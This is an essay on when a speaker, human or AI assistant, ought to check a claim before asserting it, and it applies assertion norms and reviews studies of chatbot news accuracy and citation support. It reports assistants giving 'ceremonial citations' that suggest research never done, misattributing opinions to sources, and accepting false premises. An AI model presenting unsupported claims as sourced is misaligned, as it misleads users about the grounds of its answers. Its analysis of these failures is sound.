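The philosopher Jane Friedman holds that someone should not inquire into a question while knowing the answer. Woodard's *Why Double-Check?* (2022) reconstructs her argument. Checking is a kind of inquiry, and anyone who inquires suspends judgement. It is irrational to suspend judgement on a claim while believing it, and knowledge requires belief, so nobody should check a claim while knowing it. Friedman counts checking among the ways a reasonable person maintains her beliefs, but her view implies that a person should stop believing a claim while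 she checks it.

Woodard denies that inquiring into a question requires suspending judgement on it. A person can believe something while remaining open to being wrong or to having better grounds for the belief. In one of Woodard's examples, Riley solves an algebra problem, comes to know that *x* is 15, and then puts 15 back into the equation to become more confident. In another, scientists who know from light microscopy that blood platelets contain dense bodies look for them again with an electron microscope. The two methods could go wrong in different ways, so agreement between them protects the belief against more kinds of error. People also check to be certain, to know that they know, or to make a belief more likely to survive new evidence.

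Both sides appeal to what sounds natural. Friedman observes that "I know that I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds confused. Woodard answers that "I know that I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sounds fine. The example of the scientists is a better argument than either sentence, because it would be odd if they had to stop believing in dense bodies to study them with a better microscope.

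Other philosophers think that checking destroys knowledge, or shows that there was none. Some hold that belief requires practical certainty, which a person who checks seems to lack. Others hold that whether we can truly say someone knows depends on which possible errors are under discussion, and checking draws attention to such errors. Woodard's best reply compares two students in a mathematics exam. Alysha prepared well and has time to check her answers, while Brad knows many of the same answers but has no time left. If checking destroyed knowledge, Alysha would temporarily know less than Brad because she was more careful.

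A third argument depends on the stakes. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that if you know something, you may stop inquiring into it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this principle with several others linking knowledge to action. In an example from Jessica Brown, a surgeon examined her patient in clinic that morning and believes that the left kidney should be removed. Brown says that the surgeon knows this but must still check the chart before operating. Fantl and McGrath would have to say that if the surgeon really must check, she doesn't yet know. Woodard is sympathetic to Brown's description but defends only the weaker claim that people who know may check.

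On both descriptions, the surgeon should check the chart. They differ over whether the knowledge norm lets her tell a colleague which kidney it is before she checks. If the stakes prevent her from knowing, the norm forbids her to answer without hedging until she has checked. If she knows despite the stakes, the norm permits her to answer, and the duty to check must come from something other than the norm.

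Checking can also become irrational. Friedman imagines someone who sees that the stove is off before leaving for work, then starts to wonder and looks again, over and over. According to Palmira's *Higher-Order Evidence and the Duty to Double-Check*, Friedman's explanation is that the person either gains or loses evidence by looking repeatedly. If they gain evidence, the case for believing that the stove is off eventually becomes so strong that further inquiry is irrational. If they lose evidence, they eventually have too little to go on believing it.

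### Evidence of one's own unreliability

Palmira thinks people sometimes have a duty to check, and that this duty doesn't depend on the stakes. In one example, Andrea adds up the prices of the dishes at dinner in her head and correctly concludes that she owes $45. Someone trustworthy then tells her that she has taken a pill that is very likely to disrupt her arithmetic without her noticing. In fact the pill has had no effect. Andrea has no new evidence about the bill, but she now has what philosophers call higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether she responded correctly to the evidence she already had.

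According to Palmira, anyone who receives strong evidence of this kind ought to check the original claim. Andrea can check it directly, by using a calculator or asking the manager. She can also check indirectly, by getting tested for the pill's effects or finding out whether her informant is reliable about pills.

The argument starts from Palmira's assumption that inquiry aims at knowledge. To judge how well Andrea responds to the warning, we should consider similar situations in which she receives it and the pill works as expected. In those situations she would be wrong about the $45, and checking would reveal that the bill was, say, $43. Checking is therefore a reliable way for her to learn the right amount.

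This can't be the whole argument, because a calculator would be a reliable way to learn the amount even if nobody had mentioned a pill. The warning matters because keeping her belief without checking would normally serve her well if there were no warning, but after one it would leave her wrong in many similar cases. Palmira makes this comparison through Andrea's friend John, who trusts her less when she ignores the warning, even though she happened to be right.

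Palmira also concludes that Andrea may not simply keep her belief. If she were permitted to keep it, she would be permitted to treat the question as settled, and she ought not to do that if she ought to check. This doesn't conflict with Woodard's view that someone can know a claim while checking it, because Andrea, unlike Riley, isn't free to stop checking. If Andrea may not treat the question as settled, she presumably shouldn't tell the table flatly that she owes $45 either.

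David Thorstad denies that there are any epistemic norms of inquiry, meaning rules about how to inquire that belong to the theory of knowledge in the way that rules about belief do. Palmira answers two of his worries. The first is that a rule to do whatever promotes knowledge would produce absurd duties, such as an epistemic duty for a hungry scientist to eat a sandwich because it would help her think. The second is that we don't seem to assess people by such norms.

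Palmira replies to the sandwich objection that an activity comes under epistemic norms only if the relevant community treats it as a standard part of inquiry, as scientists treat experiments but not lunch. On the second worry, Palmira points to John, whose loss of trust in Andrea looks like epistemic criticism rather than a complaint that she has wasted money. The second reply is more convincing than the first, which makes the question of which duties are epistemic depend on convention. But a defender of Thorstad could say that John is criticising Andrea's belief. If she had said that she no longer knew what she owed, it is less clear that she would have failed in any epistemic duty by not using a calculator.

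Palmira would say that Andrea had a duty to check, even if she had no interest in the bill, though practical concerns can outweigh that duty. If Andrea is late to meet a friend at the airport, she should leave. Palmira treats duties based on stakes differently. When a secret service has credible evidence that another country will launch a nuclear attack, it may be reasonable for the service to believe that the attack will happen, and its duty to investigate further is practical.

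### Four duties and the norms of assertion

"Check before you speak" can therefore refer to several duties. A speaker may need enough warrant for what she says. She may need to check when an error would have serious consequences, as the surgeon does, or when there is a sign of error, as Andrea does. Or she may need to say that she has not checked, as Matilda could have done.

A norm of assertion sets a condition on speaking, and a speaker can always avoid breaking it by staying silent, so no such norm requires anyone to check. At most, it forbids a speaker to assert a claim without hedging until she has the standing to do so, whether from checking or from something else. Matilda could have postponed the appointment, and Andrea could say that she isn't sure.

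The knowledge norm clearly includes the duty to have enough warrant. It restricts the surgeon only if the stakes affect what she knows, and Andrea only if the warning takes away her knowledge. On most views the warning does take it away, because it is a defeater. But the norm doesn't require speakers to say how they know, so Matilda satisfies it when she says nothing about Nancy.

Willard-Kyle (2021), in *Surprising Suspensions*, defends a related norm, on which a speaker must be in a position to know what she asserts but need not believe it. Roughly, her evidence must be good enough that she would know the claim if she believed it on that basis. This norm permits the assertions of Stella, who teaches evolution without believing in it, and of Sebastian, a paediatrician in another of Lackey's cases. Grief over his daughter's autism has shaken Sebastian's confidence in vaccines, but he recognises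 that grief is the cause of his doubt and tells parents that vaccines don't cause autism, because all the evidence supports it. Benton notes that Lackey approves of Sebastian, who doesn't know what he says, but criticises Matilda, who does. Lackey seems to care more about whether an expert has examined the evidence than about whether the expert knows.

Being able to find something out does not put a speaker in a position to know it, in Willard-Kyle's sense. If it did, anyone with access to a library could assert almost anything. An assistant that could look up a film's release year but hasn't is in a position to know it only if what it has already stored is good enough.

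*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2021) defends a much less demanding rule, which is to say what you believe, and argues that belief requires little. Suppose Liam thinks it 55 per cent likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner, with Chinese, Thai and Italian all less likely. If asked what John is bringing, Liam can answer "He'll bring Indian." In a lottery with 2,000 tickets, Claire has bought 500 and 1,500 colleagues have one each. It seems fine to say that Claire will win, though her chance is only one in four. If 98 people have accepted an invitation and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of staying away, the host can say that 98 guests are coming, although the probability that they all will is about 37 per cent (0.99^98).

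Mandelkern and Dorst explain such cases as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring some kind of food" is more likely to be true than "He'll bring Indian", but it tells the listener almost nothing. One could object that these speakers are predicting or guessing, not asserting. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that nobody has given an independent way to separate guesses from assertions, and that some of the same rules apply to both. For example, it sounds wrong to add "but I don't know that" to either.

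Their examples work partly because the listener understands the situation. Everyone at the table realises that Liam is guessing about dinner. Mandelkern and Dorst also say that the standard for assertion varies with context. Someone who asks an assistant about a medicine may not know whether its answer is a guess. So even if a likely answer could satisfy this norm, the user would especially need to know that it was only likely.

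According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sanford Goldberg holds that the standing a speaker needs to assert something depends partly on what everyone in the conversation can reasonably assume about one another's interests and the quality of the available information. This view fits both the surgeon and the dinner guest. It also suggests that a speaker needs better grounds when good information is easy to get, as it often is for an assistant connected to a search engine.

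| Norm of assertion | Have enough warrant | Check when stakes are high | Check at a sign of error | Say that one has not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge norm | Yes, enough for knowledge | Before a flat statement, if the stakes prevent knowledge | Before a flat statement, if the sign removes knowledge | No |
| Position to know | Yes, but belief is unnecessary | Before a flat statement, if the stakes affect what one is in a position to know | Before a flat statement, if the sign takes one out of that position | No |
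| Say what you believe | Only as much as belief requires in the context | Only if the context raises the standard | Only if the sign changes what one believes | No |
| Goldberg's context-sensitive norm | Yes, but the amount varies | Often, to reach the higher standard | If the sign leaves the speaker below the standard | Not by itself |

The last duty has a different source. Benton suggests that an expert who gives a diagnosis implies that she can say as much about it as people expect of an expert, and that she should correct this impression when it is false. The duty is therefore not to mislead people, and it depends on what the hearer would otherwise assume.

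### A drug dose and a film's release year

Suppose a father asks an assistant how much of a medicine to give his daughter. The assistant can answer from recall or look up the manufacturer's leaflet. The recalled dose may well be right, particularly for a common medicine, and may even be warranted enough to count as knowledge. But a mistake could seriously harm the child, and checking takes only a few seconds. If Brown's surgeon ought to look at the chart, the assistant ought to look for the leaflet, whether or not we say it already knows the dose.

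If the assistant can't search, it should say that it hasn't looked up the dose and refer the father to the packet or a pharmacist. It may do better to give no figure, since he might act on the number and ignore the qualification. The father probably has the leaflet in the box, whereas Matilda had no such alternative to offer Derek in the room, because nobody there had seen the scans.

Suppose someone asks when the film *The Third Man* came out, and the assistant recalls 1949. An error would do little harm, and so many people have written about the film that the assistant's recall is probably very reliable. Like Sarah, who passes on a routine laboratory result, the assistant has no duty to check. But Sarah's laboratory could tell which samples were difficult, and an assistant that relies on recall for easy questions needs a comparable way to recognise hard ones.

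Then the user replies that her DVD case says 1950. This is a sign of error, so on Palmira's view the assistant should now check, even though the matter is trivial. Someone who thinks that all duties to check are practical will probably agree, because a search takes so little effort. The search would show that the film opened in Britain in 1949 and in the United States in 1950. The assistant would not be checking if it merely apologised and changed its answer to 1950, or if it asked itself whether it was sure and repeated 1949.

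The two views would differ if the search were expensive. If the assistant could settle the date only by ordering a scan from a film archive, Palmira would still recognise a duty to check, but the cost would outweigh it. On the practical view there would be no duty. On either view, the assistant should tell the user that the dates conflict and that it hasn't resolved them.

An assistant's known error rate is less clearly a sign of error in Palmira's sense. The warning about the pill made it likely that Andrea had miscalculated this bill. A low average error rate across all subjects doesn't make it likely that an assistant has the date of a famous film wrong. If such a rate counted as a sign of error, the assistant would have to check everything it said, and so would people, who all know that they sometimes make mistakes. A high error rate for a narrow class of questions is much more like the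 warning about the pill. If tests show that a model often gets children's doses of rare medicines wrong, they are a reason to doubt each dose it recalls for such a medicine. There is also reason to doubt an answer that changes each time someone asks the question, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai.

Because searching takes little effort, the practical duty to check also extends beyond emergencies. Woodard describes LeBron, who believes that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan. Boarding the wrong train would be a minor inconvenience, but checking the platform would be an even smaller one, so he would rather check. An assistant is often in the same position. But Woodard notes that anyone who gathers more evidence risks finding misleading evidence. An assistant that searches could replace a date it recalled correctly with a wrong one from an unreliable web page.

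How an assistant should disclose that it hasn't checked depends on what its users expect. Steven Schwartz thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine, so he would have assumed it had found any citation it gave him. The father needs to know whether this particular figure came from a leaflet, and he can't learn that from a general notice under every answer.

### Whether the duty falls on the assistant or its makers

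Most of these norms presuppose a speaker with beliefs, which assistants may lack. Willard-Kyle's norm doesn't require belief, only that the speaker be in a position to know. But he also holds that knowledge requires belief, so a system incapable of belief could never know anything, and it is hard to see how it could be in a position to know. A designer can still adapt the idea by asking whether someone who believed the answer on the basis of the system's information would know it.

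Checking depends less on belief. Woodard defines double-checking in terms of an earlier belief or something like it, which might exclude an assistant. Palmira disagrees, giving the example of a traveller who looks at a departures board, sees that her gate isn't listed yet, and looks again twenty seconds later. She has checked twice without having a belief about which gate is hers. An assistant that generates a dose and then searches for the leaflet does something that serves the same purpose, whatever is going on inside it.

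It is harder to say that the assistant has a duty to check. Palmira considers the principle that people ought to do only what they can, and replies that Andrea still has a duty to check even if she personally lacks the time or ability, because people in general have some control over whether they check. It is unclear whether an assistant has any control of this kind, and doubtful that it has failed in a duty by not searching if its makers decided not to give it a search tool.

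Palmira's evidence for the duty to check also fits an assistant's makers better than the assistant itself. The evidence is that John blames Andrea when he stops trusting her. We can stop trusting an assistant without blaming it, as we can with a thermometer. If anyone deserves blame, it is the people who could have arranged for the assistant to check.

A company that builds an AI assistant can be at fault for a wrong dose even if it doesn't assert the dose itself. A hospital manager who decides which blood samples need a specialist's attention diagnoses nobody, but she can be at fault if her system lets difficult cases through. The company likewise decides whether the assistant can search, which questions should prompt a search, and what it says when it hasn't searched. The company may also have evidence that neither the father nor the assistant has during the conversation. If its tests show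 that the model often recalls children's doses wrongly, that evidence is equivalent to the warning about the pill. The company can't verify every answer in advance, but it can make the assistant consult a leaflet before giving any dose.

In *Assertion, Uniqueness and Epistemic Hypocrisy*, Carter suggests a further test of whether a speaker's grounds are good enough. Nina hears from an adoption agency that a husky is safe with children. She tells her friend Irene, who has a child, and Irene adopts the dog. Nina wants a husky too, but she would not have adopted one without better evidence of its safety. Carter thinks Irene can complain even if Nina knew the dog was safe, because Nina herself would not have acted on the grounds she offered Irene.

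The people who build an assistant can be hypocrites in this way, though the assistant itself can't, because it has no child to put at risk. If they would check the leaflet before giving their own children a dose the assistant recalled, they shouldn't let it state that dose to someone else without qualification.

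## News answers with sources: does looking a claim up count as checking it?

An assistant can look up a drug dose in the manufacturer's leaflet. Questions about the news seldom have a single authoritative source like this, so the assistant must choose among pages by broadcasters, ministries, campaigners and strangers. Many people now rely on its choice. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 per cent of respondents used chatbots for news. The answers usually come with links, which a user may take as a sign that the assistant has checked its claims.

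### How good the answers are

The newest large set of figures comes from *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six chatbots with web search over fourteen days in February 2026. A language model turned each day's stories from six BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Four of the six chatbots got more than 90 per cent right, with Gemini 3 Flash the best at 95.6 per cent. GPT-5 scored 85 per cent, and the older and smaller GPT-4o mini scored 69 per cent. Search raised scores from between 51 and 61 per cent to between 89 and 97 per cent, because the events were more recent than the chatbots' training.

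Real users don't supply five possible answers with their questions. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, the average score fell from 87 per cent to about 71 per cent. Every chatbot also did worst in Hindi, where the average multiple-choice score was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other languages.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented old information as current. Several also gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

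The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a much broader assessment with the BBC, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In 18 countries, 22 public broadcasters put 30 shared questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers from May and June 2025 on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part, the journalists did not know which assistant had written an answer.

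They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing issues were the most common, with significant ones in 31 per cent of answers, while 20 per cent had significant accuracy issues. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers, compared with 15 to 24 per cent for the other three assistants.

These results don't contradict the high scores from 2026, because the two studies measured different things. An answer can get every fact right and still have a significant sourcing issue if it gives no link. The broadcasters also began each question by asking the assistant to use their own material where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to RTVE" (the Spanish broadcaster) without linking to RTVE's material, and the EBU and BBC think the request may have prompted this. The sourcing figure may therefore overstate the problem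 for users who don't ask for a particular broadcaster. This is less of a concern for the accuracy figure, since all four assistants fell between 18 and 22 per cent.

The EBU was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, although companies had replaced many of the models by then. The only like-for-like comparison over time uses the BBC's own questions and journalists. In that comparison, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in the BBC's first study to 37 per cent about six months later.

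### From a question to a citation

When an assistant uses retrieval, its search returns a ranked list of pages. The system selects only some of them and gives the model their text or extracts from it. The model then marks which page goes with which sentence of its answer. Some systems instead add citations by looking for pages that match sentences the model has already written.

The search can fail. Suzgun and colleagues sorted 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 per cent of them, the chatbot had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 33 per cent, it had found a page on the right topic but with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, but chatbots found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered from those. Chatbots had found the right page but misread it in only 3 per cent of the errors.

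The page itself can also be a poor source. Czech Radio noticed that ChatGPT and Copilot had both cited a site that Czech military intelligence had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports a similar finding by Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation. But citing a propaganda outlet does not mean accepting its claims. The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

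A model can retrieve a good source and still misreport it. Gemini's answer to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT was that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs were a punishment for the two countries' failure to stop fentanyl trafficking.

Other citations have no visible connection with the answer. In late May 2025, ChatGPT told Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, that Pope Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April. Among the sources it cited was the Wikipedia article about Yle. Yle's analysts call such references "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without supporting the claim. A reader can't tell when the system added such a link, but the claim can't have come from a page that doesn't contain it.

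Finally, an assistant can correctly cite a page that is wrong or out of date. Copilot said that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a 2006 BBC article about one.

### How often cited pages support the claims

Research agents, which run many searches and write long reports with citations, make more of these mistakes than the news scores might suggest. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the accounting firm PwC tested 14 models as research agents. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

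This is a strict test. An AI judge scored a claim as unsupported if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the verdict was uncertain, and a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. Some of the unsupported claims are therefore probably true, and some may have had support on a page the agent read but didn't cite. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4. Strict scoring doesn't explain this drop as easily. The researchers suggest that a model with too much material attributes facts to the wrong sources.

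Other tests give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark on which cited pages supported the claims 78 per cent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 per cent for Claude with search. On another benchmark, from 2026, the best system scored only 65 per cent for citation quality. The same paper reports that between 3 and 13 per cent of cited web addresses are made up. Because the results vary so much, a user can't assume any particular rate for the assistant she is using.

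In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which claims stop matching their sources. They studied three open-source research systems that divide the work among several programs, called agents. One agent searches and summarises, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to the game of telephone, in which players whisper a message along a line. They checked each agent's output against only the material that agent had received.

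Agents that summarised one document at a time did best, making mistakes in 1 to 15 per cent of the sentences sampled. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that wrote notes from many summaries made mistakes in 71 per cent. AI-Q's orchestrator introduced 85 per cent of the errors that reached the final reports. In roughly three in ten of those errors, the orchestrator's material did not support the sentence at all. The rest were citation mistakes. The material supported the sentence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the sentence relied on a note that had no citation.

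These two kinds of error affect warrant differently. If the agent made the sentence up, it isn't based on anyone's knowledge. If the agent only lost the citation, the sentence may still come from someone who knew, so on the chain view a user could learn from it, even though she can't find out who that person was.

A reader can't judge an answer's accuracy by how many links it has. Of the six chatbots in the BBC test, GPT-5 cited sources second most often but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them least often and came third.

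### What a link restores

Training loses the sources of most of what a model recalls, and retrieval can restore some of them. If the assistant says that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890 and links to the bridge owners' page, the user has a speaker to assess. She can ask whether the owners would know, and she can read the page. On the chain view, this helps her find out whether her belief goes back to someone who knew.

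But the link shows where the answer came from only if the assistant used the page. If it recalled "1890" and then searched for a page to cite, the citation is misleading about how the assistant got the date, though it may still be useful. If the user opens the page and finds the date there, she learns it from the owners, and the assistant has helped her as a librarian would. If she doesn't open it, she relies on the assistant to have matched the page to the claim. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. For everyone else, the link's usefulness depends on how often such links support the claims beside them.

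A user can also follow every step in a chain of sources and still not learn who made a claim or on what grounds. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it said that the gesture was part of his appeals to white supremacists and other groups. It attributed this to a Wikipedia page but gave no link. The Wikipedia page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and cites an article in *Le Monde*, which is behind a paywall.

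However, the cited page doesn't have to be the original. Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC, yet it correctly answered 90 per cent of the questions drawn from BBC stories. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site, and Suzgun and colleagues think that chatbots that comply find the same facts elsewhere. On the chain view, an intermediary is acceptable. But several intermediaries that look like separate sources may have copied the same original.

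### "The ministry says that twelve people died"

Suppose a user asks how many people a flood has killed. The assistant finds a statement from the interior ministry and can answer either "Twelve people died" or "The ministry says that twelve people died."

The second answer is true if the ministry said so, even if the real number is thirty. To give it properly, the assistant needs good grounds for thinking that the statement is genuine, that the assistant has understood it and that the ministry hasn't since revised it. The ministry's own website provides nearly all of these grounds. To give the first answer properly, the assistant needs good grounds for a claim about the flood. The ministry's statement provides them only if the ministry could count the dead and had no strong reason to misreport the number. Otherwise the assistant needs other evidence, such as figures from hospitals. Under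 the knowledge norm, a speaker who knows only what the ministry said may assert the second answer but not the first.

The difference is smaller when a source makes a claim true by announcing it. If the ministry says that applications for flood relief close on 1 June, they normally do, so an assistant with good reason to believe the ministry said this also has good reason to believe that the deadline is 1 June.

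Assistants confuse reporting an opinion with holding it, both in their own statements and in what they attribute to sources. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. Gemini told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "CBC News emphasizes" the role of climate change in the Los Angeles fires. CBC's journalists could trace this only to interviews with experts, whose opinion Gemini had attributed to the broadcaster.

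An assistant can still be wrong when it puts "according to" in front of a claim, because it is then making a claim about the source. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of a Georgian broadcaster, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The broadcaster had not said this, so the attribution was false whatever Musk did.

A true report can also mislead. Someone who asks for a death toll and gets the ministry's figure will normally assume that the figure is worth having. If the assistant has also found evidence that the ministry hides deaths, it should say so. The user has to decide whether to trust the ministry, and she can't do that well without this evidence.

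### When a search is a check

Assistants often search to find a claim rather than to check one. An assistant asked about this morning's flood, for example, has no figure stored, so it searches for one. This is a good way to find out, but an assistant that reads one page and repeats its figure has not checked that figure, as it would by consulting a second source.

When an assistant recalls that *The Third Man* came out in 1949 and then searches, the search is a check if a page with a different date could change the answer. A search for something to cite doesn't meet this condition if the assistant passes over every page that disagrees. A search that includes those pages can still fail if the assistant then ignores what it finds. Suzgun and colleagues attribute 8 per cent of the wrong answers to cases in which a chatbot had relevant evidence and overrode it with its own reasoning or prior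 beliefs.

The false claim may also come from the user. Suzgun and colleagues changed details in some of their questions so that the questions assumed something false. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70 per cent on these, and the most vulnerable one accepted the invented detail 64 per cent of the time. The chatbots could search, but they often did not use it to check the user's assumptions.

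How much a search checks also depends on what the assistant is going to say. Opening the ministry's website thoroughly checks the claim "The ministry says that twelve people died", but it only partly checks "Twelve people died", and it doesn't check whether the ministry is honest.

### Two pages with one origin

Checking a claim helps most when the new source would not repeat the same mistake. We can see how much this matters from the rule for updating odds, under which ChatGPT's assurance to Steven Schwartz was nearly worthless. Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent confident of a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1, and it consults the kind of page that confirms a true claim 95 per cent of the time.

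Suppose a reader is 80 per cent confident in an assistant's claim, which is odds of 4 to 1, and checks it against a page that would confirm it 95 per cent of the time if it were true. If the page's author worked independently, the page might confirm a false claim only 20 per cent of the time. Confirmation then multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75, which raises them to 19 to 1 and the reader's confidence to 95 per cent. But if the page's author and the assistant both got the claim from the same place, and the claim is false, the page will probably contain the same falsehood. If the page would confirm a false claim 80 per cent of the time, confirmation multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises them to 4.75 to 1 and confidence to about 83 per cent.

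An assistant often can't tell which kind of page it has found. If both kinds are equally likely, the page confirms false claims 50 per cent of the time on average. The same calculation gives the right level of confidence when the page doesn't confirm the claim.

| Kind of page | How often it confirms a falsehood | Confidence if it confirms | Confidence if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 95% | 20% |
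| Equally likely to be either | 50% | 88% | 29% |
| Same origin | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| Same origin, and as likely to confirm a falsehood as a truth | 95% | 80% | 80% |

Extra pages help only if they are also independent of one another. Three independent pages that all confirm the claim would raise confidence above 99 per cent, but one independent page and two exact copies of it would leave confidence at 95 per cent, even if the answer links to all three.

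Shared origins seem common. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in the BBC test, even though five of the six news services were in other languages. Radio-Canada found that 58 per cent of the sources ChatGPT gave it were Wikipedia pages. Suzgun and colleagues found chatbots from all four companies making similar wrong substitutions. Agreement between two assistants may therefore only mean that both found the same unsuitable page.

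AI-written pages could make this worse. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of newly published American news articles. Suzgun and colleagues, citing the same research, add that newspapers rarely disclosed their use of AI and that it was most common at smaller local outlets. The estimate measures how common such articles are, not how often assistants cite them. It also includes articles that may be good evidence. If a reporter attends a council meeting and has a model write up her notes, the article is based on what she saw, so it can confirm or correct what an assistant says about the meeting.

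The danger comes from pages that take their facts, as well as their wording, from a model. In training, a model could learn the councillor's wrong birthday from the local newspaper that printed it or the twenty websites that copied it. A local news site could then use the model to write a profile of her. If an assistant later recalled the same date, searched for it and cited the profile, the citation would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' tests, because the link works, the page is about the right person and it supports the claim exactly. Yet the profile is one more copy of the newspaper's mistake, so finding it should hardly raise anyone's confidence in the date.

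## Proposed rules for when an assistant may state something as fact

If an assistant recalls a councillor's birthday and then finds the same date in an AI-written profile, the profile gives it hardly any more reason to state the date. Its developers need a rule for when it may state such a date as fact and when it should look further or say that it doesn't know.

Evans and colleagues (2021) proposed an early rule in *Truthful AI*: AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. People can apply this standard without settling whether an assistant has beliefs, which is hard to do with a rule against lying. It also excuses errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But it doesn't specify how likely a falsehood must be before it is unacceptable, or how much effort a system should make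 to check.

### A threshold for confidence

Kalai and colleagues suggest a way to put a number on the likelihood. They blame many invented answers on tests that reward guessing, so they propose adding an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*, such as 75 per cent. A right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

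If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model maximises its score by answering above the threshold and abstaining below it. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. (The paper gives the penalty at 75 per cent as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Ordinary right-or-wrong marking is the same rule with a threshold of zero, so guessing is always worthwhile.

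Some human exams, including India's JEE and NEET, already deduct points for wrong answers. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies with the question, the product and its users. Kalai and colleagues think developers would struggle to agree on the right confidence thresholds if tests left them unstated, so they want each test to state its threshold, even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single model could then be the best at every threshold by answering more or fewer questions as instructed. Without a stated threshold, the best model depends on how much one minds errors.

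Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, right answers minus wrong ones, which amounts to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent for answering. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 on this measure and Gemini 4 Argon scores 46. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, they would be almost level, at 43 and 42. With a 9-point penalty, Fable would score −29 and Argon 30. These recalculations are a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more often if its instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

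Wu and colleagues (2025) wrote explicit penalties into their prompts, and Damani and colleagues (2025) train models to reason about their uncertainty, with rewards that depend on more than whether the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues, who cite both, would go further and put thresholds into the mainstream tests that companies already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench. Testers could then compare a model's right and wrong answers at several thresholds to see whether it abstains when it should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state a probability.

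The rule works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident of its answers to a certain kind of question but gets only half of them right. At a threshold of 75 per cent, it will answer them all. Its confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per question, but it will lose an average of 1 point. Penalties in training could make it more cautious, but an instruction in the prompt can't give it information it lacks about its own reliability.

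### What a lookup is worth

Kalai and colleagues compare answering only with abstaining, but the same scoring can be used to value checking first. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and an assistant is 80 per cent confident of an answer. Stating it immediately is worth (0.80 − 0.75)/0.25, or 0.2 points. Suppose also that a lookup would leave the assistant 97 per cent confident in its answer, which would then be worth 0.88 points. After deducting 0.1 points for the time and money the lookup takes, checking first is worth 0.78 points, almost four times as much as answering immediately.

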